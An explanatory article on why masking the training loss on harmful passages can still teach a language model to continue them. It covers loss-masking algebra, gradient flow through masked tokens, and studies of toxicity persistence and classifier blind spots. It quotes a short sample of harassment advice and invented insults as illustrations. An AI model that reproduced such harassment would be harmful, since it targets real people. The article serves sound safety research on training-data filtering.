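# How masking harmful passages in training can still teach a language model to continue them

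## Loss masking and the text it leaves in training

Loss masking trains a language model on a document without training it to reproduce every part. A developer picks out certain passages, usually because they are toxic, dangerous or private, and leaves their words out of the training loss. The passages stay in the document, so the model still processes them when it predicts the text that follows. Researchers have proposed the technique for harmful text because it could yield a model that recognises abuse or dangerous instructions without having been trained to write them. The difficulty is that the loss applies again as soon as the passage ends, and the text that follows an insult or a threat often continues in the same vein.

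An invented thread on a baking forum illustrates the difficulty. Someone posts a photo and writes, "My first sourdough. It came out flat." A second member answers, "Only an idiot could ruin bread that badly." A third adds, "Seriously. He'll be back next week with another one for us all to laugh at." A fourth writes, "Try a longer proof and a hotter oven."

Suppose a developer wants to train on this thread without teaching the model to insult people, and uses a classifier that scores each sentence for toxicity. The classifier flags the sentence in the second post that contains an abusive word, and the developer masks the whole sentence. The third post contains no abusive word. Taken alone, "He'll be back next week" could be a friendly remark about a regular customer, so the classifier may well pass it. If it does, the sentence stays in the training signal and trains the model, a little, to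 follow an insult with mockery. The fourth post also stays in, and it trains the model to give a useful answer to someone who has just been abused, which the developer would welcome.

### How a language model learns from text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, which are called the context or prefix. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but for most purposes here a reader can think of a token as a word.

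Training needs a measure of how wrong each prediction was. The usual one is cross-entropy loss, which for a single position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text goes on with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. For a document of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the training loss is the sum over all positions:

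L = Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower this sum. This raises the probability the model gives to the tokens that occurred, in the contexts where they occurred. During pretraining, a developer repeats this process over a vast body of text.

The model generates text from these same probabilities. A program samples a token from the distribution, adds it to the context, runs the model again to get a new distribution, and repeats. Raising a word's probability in one context therefore makes the model more likely to produce that word in similar contexts in use, which is why changing the loss can change the model's behaviour.

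*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles that every token has in training. The model learns to predict the token (its target role) and learns to use it for predicting later tokens (its context role). In the baking thread, "idiot" is a target once, after "Only an", and then context for every remaining word. The loss on "idiot" measures only how well the model predicts it, and the word's effects as context appear in the losses on later tokens.

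### The masked loss

Loss masking puts a weight in front of each term of the sum:

L = Σᵢ mᵢ · (−log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The weight mᵢ is 0 if the developer has masked token i and 1 otherwise. In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) start with a list of ones as long as the document, find the tokens to protect, set their entries to zero, and multiply each token's loss by its entry before summing the losses. They trace the idea to the developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, who used it to train a model to answer questions without also training it to write them.

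Each weight applies to the token being predicted. Setting the weight of "idiot" to zero removes only the loss term that would have trained the model to predict "idiot" after "Only an". The term for "Seriously", the first word of the next post, still has weight 1, and its context runs from "My first sourdough" through "that badly", including the insult.

Masked tokens also stay visible to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most current language models) draws on earlier tokens when it computes a prediction. This is central to the method that Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) present in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They point out that the model's internal representation of a masked token still changes during training, but only according to how well it helps predict the unmasked tokens after it. *EKLAV*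 (2026) makes the same point in terms of gradients, which the training algorithm uses to work out which way to move each parameter. It concerns a student model that learns from a teacher model's written reasoning, with the loss falling only on the answer. A masked reasoning token has no loss of its own, but the loss on the answer can still send gradients back through it.

Loss masking leaves the unwanted tokens visible to the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compare it with removal, which replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder and masks the loss on the placeholder too. Under removal, "Seriously" would come after a run of blanks, so the model could learn nothing there about how people respond to insults. Rathi and Radford describe a tradeoff in which masking gives the model coherent context for the text developers want to keep,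 but may also let it build a working representation of the material they want to keep out.

Yuan and colleagues found that masking the loss on bad tokens did little to limit their influence as context for later predictions. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training corpus with plausible but wrong words chosen by a small language model, then masked the loss at exactly those positions. This recovered none of the damage, which they measured as the rise in loss on clean text. Compared with training without a mask, the damage was 13% greater for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and about the same for SmolLM2. When they instead kept every loss and marked the corrupted positions in the input, so that later predictions could take the marks into account, they recovered 39% of the damage on GPT-2 and 41% on SmolLM2. Masking may have done poorly partly because it discarded a tenth of the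 training targets. The experiment also used wrong words rather than harmful ones, so it bears on harmful text only by analogy. It does show that a developer can mask every bad token and still leave their influence on later predictions untouched.

Some researchers mask tokens because the model still uses them as context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inserts a marker token into the training text and masks its loss wherever it appears, so that the model learns to condition on the marker but never to emit it. After further training on risky advice, the model trained with the mask behaved much more safely than an otherwise identical model trained without it. The cause of this difference is unclear.

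### Why developers mask when they could delete

The alternative is to drop any document that contains harmful text, and many developers filter their corpora this way. Wang and colleagues object that a model with no exposure to toxic writing is worse at recognising it, which matters if the model has to moderate content or respond sensibly to an abusive user. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), keeps toxic sentences in the context but does not apply the ordinary loss to them. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) extend the argument for exposure to hazardous biology, claiming that a model refuses more precisely the more of the hazardous material it knows. Across 24 training runs, those that retained more hazardous knowledge also tended to confine their refusals more closely to hazardous questions (a rank correlation of 0.54). Unlike SLUNG, their method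 trains on the hazardous sentences in full and masks only a marker placed in front of them.

The case for exposing models to harmful text probably depends on the kind of harm. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that models trained with medical tokens removed could still learn to refuse medical questions. They argue this is because telling familiar text from unfamiliar text is easier than judging whether a remark made up entirely of common words is toxic.

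A second reason to mask is that it keeps the harmless rest of the document in training. Dropping the baking thread would lose the opening post and the advice about the oven along with the insult and the jeer. Rathi and Radford argue that unwanted material often appears in short runs inside otherwise benign documents, and that models can learn from these runs, as GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. A developer who filters whole documents must then choose between discarding a good deal of benign text and letting the short runs through. Working token by token makes this tradeoff less severe.

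Both works gave a new purpose to an older idea. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) had already fed whole documents to a model while applying the loss only to the tokens most worth learning, to make training more efficient.

### Masked, following and unrelated tokens

When a developer masks a span (a run of consecutive tokens labelled harmful), the tokens in the training corpus differ in their weight in the loss and in the text that comes before them.

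| Kind of token | In the baking thread | Weight | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | The insult | 0 | The opening post and the earlier words of the insult |
| Following | The jeer and the baking advice | 1 | Includes the whole insult |
| Unrelated | The opening post, and all documents with no masked span | 1 | Contains no masked text |

The opening post counts as unrelated even though it shares a page with the insult, because the model predicts from left to right and its context never includes later text. The tokens following the insult include both the jeer and the advice. Both have the same weight and the same insult in their context, so the formula does not distinguish between them.

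The text that follows masked passages can make up a large part of what training uses. Wang and colleagues took about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter and scored them sentence by sentence. For the masked version of their method, they withheld the loss from every sentence scoring above 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a cutoff so strict that it might also have caught the jeer in the baking thread. Even so, 97 million tokens, or 46%, fell below the cutoff and kept their loss. Some of those must come before the first flagged sentence in their document, so the share that follows a flagged sentence is smaller. Wang and colleagues want the model to train on these following tokens because, in their view, predicting the unflagged words after a toxic sentence forces it to make sense of that sentence. The model is trained the same way when the unflagged words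 are themselves hostile, and then making sense of an insult includes expecting more hostility.

### Entering and continuing

A model can produce harmful text by entering it or by continuing it. Entering means starting harmful text from an ordinary context, as the second poster does by responding to a photograph of flat bread with an insult. Continuing means carrying on harmful text already in the context, as the third poster does. Entering depends on the probability the model assigns to a harmful token after harmless ones, and continuing depends on the probability it assigns to a harmful token after harmful ones.

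Masking the second post removes the training signal for entering in that thread, because the model isn't trained to predict "Only an idiot" after "It came out flat". It also removes some of the signal for continuing, because the rest of the sentence after "idiot" is a continuation and is masked too. The model is still trained to continue past the end of the masked span, where the third post takes up the insult in clean words. When the model is in use, someone else can do the entering, such as a user who pastes an abusive message into a chat.

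In one small experiment with a harmless phrase, masking stopped a model from producing the phrase on its own but did not weaken its tendency to continue it. Kosireddy and Lucas fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with about 125 million parameters on the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence. They inserted an odd three-word phrase at a random place in the body of 100 emails and ended each of those emails with a fixed sentence announcing a watermark. They masked the phrase and left the sentence in the loss. When they sampled 100 texts from a nearly empty prompt, the phrase never appeared, while it appeared 6% of the time for a model trained without the mask. When they prompted the masked model with the phrase, it produced the watermark sentence 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the model trained without the mask.

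Kosireddy and Lucas suggest that the apparent gain from 75% to 89% may be an artefact of the small samples, so it would be unwise to rely on it. The watermark was also a single sentence repeated word for word in 100 emails over three passes through the data, which is close to ideal for memorisation. Replies to an insult vary widely, so a model that trains on them has to learn a more general pattern.

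## What the loss teaches at tokens that follow a masked span

In the watermark experiment, the masked model never started the odd phrase on its own, but it usually continued correctly once the phrase was in its prompt. The same pattern is likely with other text, because the loss has separate terms for a passage and for the text that follows it, and masking removes only the passage's term. Some algebra shows what an ideally trained model would predict after a masked passage, and how much that prediction depends on the labeller, the classifier or rule that decides which tokens to mask.

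### Separating entering from continuing

Suppose an ordinary context c leads into a harmful passage h, and a sequel s comes after h. The probability that the model gives to the passage and the sequel together is a product:

p(h, s | c) = p(h | c) × p(s | c, h)

Here p(h | c) is the probability of entering, taken over the whole passage, and p(s | c, h) is the probability of continuing. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss on this stretch of the document splits in two:

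−log p(h, s | c) = −log p(h | c) − log p(s | c, h)

If the labeller flags h and passes s, the mask removes −log p(h | c) from the loss but leaves −log p(s | c, h) the same as in ordinary training.

Suppose a conventionally trained model answers one forum post in 1,000 with an insult and follows its own insult with mockery 60% of the time. It then produces both in 6 of every 10,000 replies. Masking the insults might cut their rate a hundredfold, to one post in 100,000, so that both appear in 6 of every million replies. A developer who tested the model on ordinary prompts would see a large improvement. But if a user's prompt already contains the insult, the model still follows it with mockery 60% of the time.

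Some evidence also indicates that a token's effect as context depends on different things from its effect as a target. Yuan and colleagues gave a model the same wrong words either only as prediction targets or only as context. As targets, wrong words that fitted the preceding text raised held-out loss by 0.06 to 0.09 less than random words did. As context, they raised it by 0.04 to 0.07 more. Whether a closer fit to the preceding text helped or hurt the model in the context role depended on whether the word also suited the text after it. As with their masking experiment, the analogy with harmful passages is loose, but the result suggests that the text after a passage largely determines what a model learns from having the passage as context.

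### The prediction that minimises the masked loss

Take a single context c and look at every place in the training data where it occurs. Call q(x | c) the share of those places where token x comes next, and w(x, c) the share of those occurrences of x that the labeller leaves unmasked. If the labeller always flags x after c, then w is 0, and if it never does, w is 1. The average masked loss over these places is

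L(c) = −Σₓ q(x | c) w(x, c) log p(x | c)

Without a mask every w is 1, and it is a standard result that the loss reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies q. With a mask, the weights q × w add up to less than 1. Their total, Z(c), is the share of next tokens after c that still count towards the loss. Dividing each weight by this total gives a proper probability distribution:

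p∗(x | c) = q(x | c) w(x, c) / Σₓ′ q(x′ | c) w(x′, c)

The loss can then be rewritten as

L(c) = Z(c) × [H(p∗) + D(p∗, p)]

H(p∗) is the entropy of p∗, which depends on the data and the labeller but not on the model. D(p∗, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution p lies from p∗. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the model reaches the lowest loss by predicting p∗. This means predicting each next token at its frequency among the unmasked tokens that follow c. Z(c) only affects how strongly training pushes the model towards that prediction. If the labeller flags nine in ten of the tokens that follow c, the push is a tenth as strong as it would be without masking.

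A token that the labeller always flags loses all its probability to the unmasked alternatives. Suppose "Only an" is followed by "expert" 50% of the time, "idiot" 30% and "hour" 20%. If the labeller flags every "idiot", the remaining weights are 0.5 and 0.2, so the ideal model gives "expert" a probability of 0.71, "hour" 0.29 and "idiot" 0. If the labeller misses one "idiot" in ten, the ideal probability of "idiot" is about 0.04.

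Masking a word can make it less likely, because the model still trains on unmasked occurrences of the same context. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Wherever "expert" comes next, training raises its score and lowers the score of every other token, including "idiot", in proportion to the probability that token currently has. The appearances of "idiot" would normally raise its score again, but the mask removes them from the loss. For the marker token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, w is 0 in every context, so an ideal model would never write it.

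Only differences in w between tokens affect the ideal predictions. If tokens were masked at random, regardless of their content, w would be the same for all of them and would cancel out of the formula, so the ideal predictions would be the same as without a mask.

The formula doesn't apply when the labeller flags every token that ever follows c. Z(c) is then zero, and so is the loss, whatever the model predicts. This is usually the case inside a masked span. After "Only an idiot could", the next word nearly always belongs to a sentence the labeller has flagged, so training there doesn't push the model's prediction in any direction. The prediction depends instead on the model's earlier state and on what it learns from other contexts.

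In a second experiment, Kosireddy and Lucas ended 100 emails with the signature of an invented university mascot, including a phone number, and masked the signature in one of two training runs. They prompted each model with a sign-off and the mascot's name, which made up 11 of the signature's 59 tokens. The model trained without the mask completed the signature every time, and the masked model never did. When the prompt was a single space, the unmasked model produced the signature 47% of the time and the masked model still never did. A model can't guess an invented phone number, so masking was enough to keep it from reproducing the signature. But an insult consists of common words in a common pattern, so a model trained on novels, news and unflagged arguments could probably finish one without any loss on the flagged examples.

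### A worked example

The same formula applies to whole sentences if the labeller flags each sentence entirely or not at all. When a model predicts a sentence word by word, the numerator of p∗ at each word is the unmasked frequency of all sentences that begin with the words so far, which is also the denominator at the next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words therefore cancels everything except the frequency of the whole sentence among the unmasked ones. The result is different if the labeller flags single words. If it masks only the slur in a hostile sentence, the model still trains on the hostile words around it and learns to write the sentence with some other word in the gap.

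The figures in this example are invented. After a masked sentence, 60% of next sentences continue the harmful theme and 40% do not. The labeller catches a share r of the harmful ones and flags nothing else. Out of 100 next sentences, 60 × (1 − r) harmful ones and 40 harmless ones stay in the loss, so the model learns to continue the theme at a rate of

0.6(1 − r) / [0.6(1 − r) + 0.4]

| Share of harmful next sentences caught (r) | Harmful sentences left in the loss, per 100 | Harmless sentences left, per 100 | Learned continuation rate | Expected run of further harmful sentences |
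|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 40 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 40 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 40 | 0.07 | 0.075 |

With r at 0, the labeller masks the original sentence and none of its sequels, and the model learns to continue the theme exactly as often as people do in the data. Catching half of the sequels lowers the rate only from 0.60 to 0.43, because masking a harmful sequel removes it from the total as well as from the harmful count. The labeller has to catch about 71% of the sequels to halve the rate, and more than 99% to reduce it to one in a hundred. This is difficult because the sequels often look innocuous when read alone.

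The last column assumes that after each harmful sentence the model has the same chance, p, of writing another. The chance of at least one further harmful sentence is then p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. These add up to an expected run of p / (1 − p) further harmful sentences, which in this example is 1.5(1 − r). The expected run is therefore proportional to the share of harmful sentences that the labeller misses. In real conversations, the chance can change from one sentence to the next. People often calm down after one sharp exchange, but they sometimes get worse, in which case the true run would be longer than the table suggests.

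Masking changes the kind of harmful sentence the model learns, which the average rate doesn't show. The harmful sentences left in the loss are the ones the labeller missed, so the ideal model continues in their style. In the baking thread, it would learn the jeer about next week's loaf rather than a second outright insult. A developer who then checked the model's output with the same labeller would expect to find little wrong.

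False alarms push the learned rate back up. If the labeller also flags 20% of the harmless next sentences, then at r = 0.8 the loss covers 12 harmful and 32 harmless sentences, and the rate rises from 0.23 to 0.27. If it flags harmless sentences as often as harmful ones, the rate returns to 0.60 and the mask only discards data at that point in the text.

### How the gradient passes through masked tokens

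The formula describes the end result of training. Following the gradient back through a transformer shows how a loss on the jeer can change the way the model processes the insult.

A transformer computes a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers that it updates in each layer. In each layer, attention turns every earlier hidden state into a key and a value, and the current one into a query. Comparing the query with each key determines how much that token's value contributes to the current position. A feedforward block then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state at each position into scores for the next token.

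The hidden state at each token predicts the next token, so the masked predictions are made one position earlier than the masked tokens. Suppose a developer masks "Only an idiot could ruin bread that badly." and the next word is "Seriously". The loss omits the predictions made from the token before "Only", where the target is "Only", through "badly", where the target is the full stop. The prediction of "Seriously" is made at the full stop and keeps its full weight. Although the full stop is masked, its hidden state is therefore trained directly, through every layer of the network, to predict what follows the passage. A developer can easily make the mistake of zeroing the output at each flagged position instead of the loss on each flagged token, which keeps the first harmful word in the loss and drops the first word after the passage.

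From the full stop, the gradient of the loss on "Seriously" also runs back through the keys and values into the hidden states at "idiot", "ruin" and the rest of the insult. The loss on "He'll" does the same from its own position, as does the loss on every later token that attends to the insult. *AlphaToken* (2026), which concerns the value of individual tokens in fine-tuning, writes a token's total gradient as the gradient of its own loss plus a sum over later losses. For a masked token at position t whose next token is also masked, the mask removes the token's own term and leaves the sum over the unmasked later predictions:

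Σₖ Σₗ (∂ℓₖ/∂hₖˡ) (∂hₖˡ/∂hₜˡ⁻¹) (∂hₜˡ⁻¹/∂θ)

Here ℓₖ is the loss on the prediction at a later position k, hₖˡ is the hidden state at position k after layer l, and θ denotes the model's parameters. From left to right, the factors measure how the later loss depends on the later hidden state, how that state depends through attention on the masked token's state one layer below, and how the masked token's state depends on the parameters. A masked span at the end of a training sequence has no later losses, so its tokens contribute nothing to the gradient.

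This gradient reaches only part of the network. Later positions read the hidden states that enter each layer, but not the last layer's output. A position whose prediction is masked therefore contributes no gradient to the unembedding matrix, the final normalisation step, the last layer's feedforward block, or the queries and output projection of the last layer's attention. It does contribute gradient to the last layer's keys and values and to everything in the layers below. All positions share the same parameters, so those that get no gradient here still train on unmasked tokens elsewhere.

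In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) divide the gradient into three parts relative to the hidden state at a given position, and show that these add up to the whole gradient. The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes back through attention from later losses. The shared part does not pass through that hidden state but changes the parameters that compute it. Masking the next token sets the direct part to zero and leaves the other two.

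Their toy experiments are a reasonable stand-in for a masked span. In one task, each sequence began with random tokens and ended with tokens drawn from whichever had been most frequent so far. Tracking the most frequent token doesn't help predict the random tokens, so the loss on them didn't train the model to do it. Small transformers learned to do it anyway. They did it worst when the researchers both blocked the gradient from later losses and stopped the two halves of the sequence from sharing parameters. Lifting either restriction helped. In a harder task that needed two attention steps, no model could learn the solution without the gradient from later losses. A model can therefore learn to process a stretch of text in ways that help it predict later tokens, even without a useful loss on the stretch itself.

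The shared part may matter more than the pre-cached part. Rofin and colleagues also studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They estimated how much each part of the gradient contributed to the model's record of squares that did not affect the next move. The 95% confidence interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for the shared part and 0.6 to 3.1 for the pre-cached part, and the interval for the direct part included zero.

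Work on ordinary language supports the same conclusion, at least for small models. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compared normal training with myopic training, in which no gradient passes from a later loss to an earlier hidden state. On an artificial task that rewarded computing values early for later use, the normal models' error was below 0.1 and the myopic models' was about 1 or worse, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answered zero. On natural text, myopic training made models the size of GPT-2 only slightly worse, and the features that helped them predict the next token were mostly the same ones that helped with later tokens. The difference was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that preparing for future tokens matters more as models grow.

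This probably means that in a small model the hidden states inside a masked insult come mostly from what the model has learned on other text, and the jeer adjusts them only modestly. The jeer can still have a large effect, because its loss also trains the model at the positions that predict the jeer, where it learns directly what to write after an insult. The model would still learn this if the gradient into the masked tokens were blocked.

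### Where real models depart from the ideal

The formula treats every context separately, and a long context almost never occurs twice in real text. A model that followed the formula exactly would memorise that one particular insult about bread is followed by one particular jeer. Large models do memorise some passages, but for most text they learn an average over contexts that they represent in similar ways. The 60% in the worked example represents such an average, and the formula does not determine how widely the model averages.

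Averaging across contexts can make a mask more effective than the formula implies. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements about invented authors, with the names masked, and then asked it about those authors using questions that had not appeared in training. In one training answer, the mask covers the only name that ever follows the words "a counselor and a professor," so the loss there was zero whatever the model predicted. Yet the model trained with masking used an author's name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.5% for the original model, which tended to copy names from the question. Instead of a name, the model trained with masking wrote "he" or "she" or left out the subject. The most likely explanation is that it learned to prefer unmasked words where a name might go, and applied this to contexts that the loss had never covered.

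The same averaging can make harmful text more likely in other contexts. The parameters that predict the jeer after an insult also predict replies to polite posts, so training on the jeer may make the model slightly more likely to mock someone unprompted. Harmless replies to ordinary posts are far more numerous and counteract this effect, and the balance will depend on the corpus. Training on hostile following text might also restore some ability to finish an insult inside a masked span, where the tokens don't contribute to the loss.

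Real training also stops well short of the minimum loss, and the labeller is imperfect. Rathi and Radford found that the models they trained on filtered text still produced medical words when a question contained them, but almost always used them wrongly. They also warn against judging a masked model by its loss on the kind of text the developer masked, because masking acts directly on that loss. For their largest models, they therefore added multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A developer who wants to know whether a model will continue harmful text has a similar reason to test this separately, by putting such text in the prompt and looking at what the model writes next.

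## Why following text keeps to the harmful theme and escapes the mask

The worked example assumed that 60% of the sentences after a masked sentence continue its harmful theme, then varied the share of those that the labeller catches. Researchers have measured something close to the first share in online conversations, but hardly at all in pretraining text. There is less direct evidence on the share the labeller catches, but studies of toxicity classifiers give good reasons to expect it to be low when the continuation uses clean words.

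### How often one toxic comment leads to another

The largest measurement comes from *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, for which Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) collected 1.18 million conversations that began with tweets by or about American news outlets and candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. They scored each tweet in about 17 million pairs in which one participant answered another, using Perspective API, a Google service that estimates the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. A toxic tweet drew a toxic reply 30% of the time in the news conversations and 27% of the time in the election ones, compared with 18% and 16% for non-toxic tweets.

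The pattern on Reddit is nearly the same. In *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, Shankaran and Sharma (2024) used a different classifier on a total of about 1.1 million comments from the top 100 posts in each of eight communities. Replies to toxic comments were toxic 27.9% of the time, compared with 19.3% for replies to other comments. The researchers chose communities that tolerate profanity, which probably raises both numbers.

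These rates are about half of the invented 60%, and the effect fades quickly. If the chance of another toxic comment stayed at 30% after each one, a toxic comment would be followed by an unbroken run of 0.43 more on average. Shankaran and Sharma also fitted a linear model that predicts a comment's toxicity score from the scores of the five comments above it. Raising the score of the comment directly above from 0 to 1 was associated with a rise of 0.11 in the predicted score. The same change in the next comment up was associated with a rise of 0.10, and in comments further up, with a rise of less than 0.05. Average toxicity levelled off after about three levels of reply.

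Other studies differ on how far hostility spreads in a conversation. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) reports a mean toxicity score of 0.91 for conversations in which the first reply to a toxic tweet was also toxic, and 0.03 for those in which it was not. This gap is much wider than the others, possibly in part because of how the score was built. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found several toxic comments in more than half of the toxic discussions on the software site, so a large minority contained only one.

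Speech may hold a tone for longer. In *Toxicity Begets Toxicity*, Rizwan, Deb and colleagues (2025) transcribed 12,322 episodes of American political podcasts, cut them into segments of about a minute, and examined the ten segments on either side of each highly toxic one. In the 200 most toxic stretches, annotators usually marked between two and four points where the tone, topic or level of toxicity changed, so each part between changes tended to last several minutes. The sharpest features were still most common in the highly toxic segments themselves. On the right-leaning shows, hyperbole appeared in 18% of those segments and in no more than 9% of the segments at any surrounding position. Some of that drop is inevitable, since Rizwan and colleagues picked the toxic segments for being extreme.

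None of the Twitter and Reddit rates measure how many harmful replies would escape the mask. The researchers counted a reply as toxic when a classifier flagged it, so a developer who masks with the same classifier and threshold would mask those replies too. The 70% or so that the classifier passed would stay in the loss. Some of these are probably mockery in clean words and others are kind or irrelevant, but the rates don't separate them.

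### The gap in evidence about pretraining text

The available counts for web text measure how common toxicity is, but not whether it persists. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) ran a classifier over each sentence of several corpora and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was. This flagged 5.75% of documents in C4, a corpus of web pages that its makers had filtered for offensive words. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) used Perspective API scores for documents and put the toxic share of C4 at 0.6%. The difference may mean that most pages with a toxic sentence are not toxic as a whole, so the sentence is often isolated. But the classifiers differ, and a single false alarm can flag a long page under the sentence-by-sentence rule.

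The closest thing to a direct test compares the two halves of individual sentences. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) drew 100,000 sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training data, split each in half and scored the halves separately for toxicity. The scores were slightly anti-correlated (r = −0.08), and the researchers concluded that toxicity usually stays in one half of a sentence. This is only weak evidence against strong persistence, partly because they deliberately sampled as many highly toxic sentences as mild ones. If a sentence chosen for its toxicity has a clean first half, the second half must contain the toxicity, which pushes the correlation down. The halves were also only about 12 tokens long, so the result applies better to text inside a masked sentence than to the text after it.

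The models' behaviour suggests that toxicity is more persistent. When Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first halves as prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each, at least one continuation was toxic for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the others. GPT-2 presumably learned this association from its training text, although the experiment doesn't show which parts it learned from.

A harmful passage at the end of a document has no following text, so it also matters how a developer splits the data into documents. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of formatting Reddit threads for *Dolma*, an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens. They got the best test results by making every post and comment a separate document. In that format the baking thread becomes four documents, and the jeer no longer follows the insult. A forum page that enters the corpus through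 a web crawl can still contain the whole thread in order.

All of this evidence concerns toxicity. Dangerous instructions probably continue into the following text more than toxicity does, since the sentence after step three of a procedure is usually step four, but none of these studies measured this.

### Four kinds of following text

The text after a masked passage can relate to it in different ways, and each trains the model differently. These sentences could follow "Only an idiot could ruin bread that badly."

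| Kind of following text | Example |
|---|---|
| Elaboration | "He'll be back next week with another one for us all to laugh at." |
| Reply or quotation | "Says the man who set fire to a pizza." |
| Condemnation or correction | "Don't call a beginner an idiot." |
| Change of subject | "Try a longer proof and a hotter oven." |

An elaboration continues the harmful passage in the same voice or on the same side. In a set of dangerous instructions, for example, it is the next step of the procedure. Training on elaborations teaches the model to expect more of the same once such a passage is in its context. The worked example counted them as harmful next sentences.

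Replies train the model to take the other side of the exchange, which is a chatbot's position when a user is abusive. What the model learns depends on how people reply. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (2022), based on 79,800 conversations, lists four reactions among people who received toxic replies: avoidance, revenge, countermeasures and negotiation. These people were more likely than other users to answer toxically. People who leave write nothing, so a corpus probably over-represents those who stayed and fought back. Quotations that escape the mask also train the model to repeat harmful text it has just read, because the quoted words are already in the context and the model can predict them by copying.

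Developers would most like the model to learn to condemn harmful passages and correct false or dangerous claims. But a rebuke often repeats the offending word, and Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords, slurs and similar cues. A labeller that does the same may well mask "Don't call a beginner an idiot" and leave the jeer about next week's loaf unmasked. Both mistakes teach the model to continue the harmful theme more often.

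When a reply changes the subject, the model learns that an insult needs no follow-up. Such replies also reduce the share of elaborations, as the harmless sentences did in the worked example. None of the studies of online threads sorts replies into these four kinds, so their relative frequency is unknown.

### Scoring each sentence alone

Text that elaborates on a harmful passage can escape the mask because the labeller scores it without that passage. Dolma's toxicity filter scores text this way. Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, on a public dataset of labelled comments. They used FastText, a fast and simple method that represents a text by averaging vectors for its words. The pipeline splits each web page into sentences, scores each sentence separately, and deletes any that score above a threshold. A developer could use the same scores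 for masking instead, by setting the loss on those sentences to zero.

The classifier scores each sentence alone, so the score can't depend on the sentence before it. For example, advice on harassing a former partner might read: "Ring her at three in the morning and hang up. Then do it again." Suppose that "Then do it again" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, ten times after something harmful and 990 times after something harmless, such as a stretch or a piano scale. The classifier gives all 1,000 copies the same score. If the score is well calibrated, it will be about 0.01, and at a threshold of 0.4 every copy stays in the loss, including the ten that follow harmful text. Masking only those ten would require the weight w in the masked loss to be low after harmful passages and high elsewhere, which only a labeller that reads some of the preceding text can provide.

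People also have trouble judging whether short extracts are toxic. Welbl and colleagues observed that 20 tokens, the usual length of a test continuation, can be too few to judge toxicity. They also found that human ratings agreed better with the automatic scores when the text was longer. Many sentences in a forum post are shorter than 20 tokens.

Many sentences in a harmful document look harmless when read alone. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of model responses to train a monitor that can interrupt harmful output. It contains 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts, averaging about 21 sentences each. A language model labelled 46% of those sentences harmful. A developer who masked only the labelled sentences would still train the model on more than half of the sentences. Most of these probably come after at least one harmful sentence,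 because the harmful words were spread fairly evenly throughout the responses. Some may be harmless asides or warnings.

### Where the masked span ends

Finding the edges of a harmful passage is difficult. In 2021 the SemEval workshop, which runs competitions in language processing, asked teams to mark the words that make a post toxic. Yan and Tayyar Madabushi (2021), in *UoB at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, report that the best of 91 teams reached an F1 score of 0.708. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful tokens that a labeller finds, with precision, the share of flagged tokens that are harmful. A perfect labeller scores 1. The paper's baseline model scored 0.04 below the winner. From the counts given, it found 1,829 of 2,511 toxic tokens, a recall of 73%, but also flagged 1,466 tokens that the annotators had not marked, giving a precision of 56%.

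Ignoring false alarms, that recall would be just enough to halve the learned rate in the worked example. But it applies to toxic words within a single post, and elaborations that use clean language are surely harder to detect.

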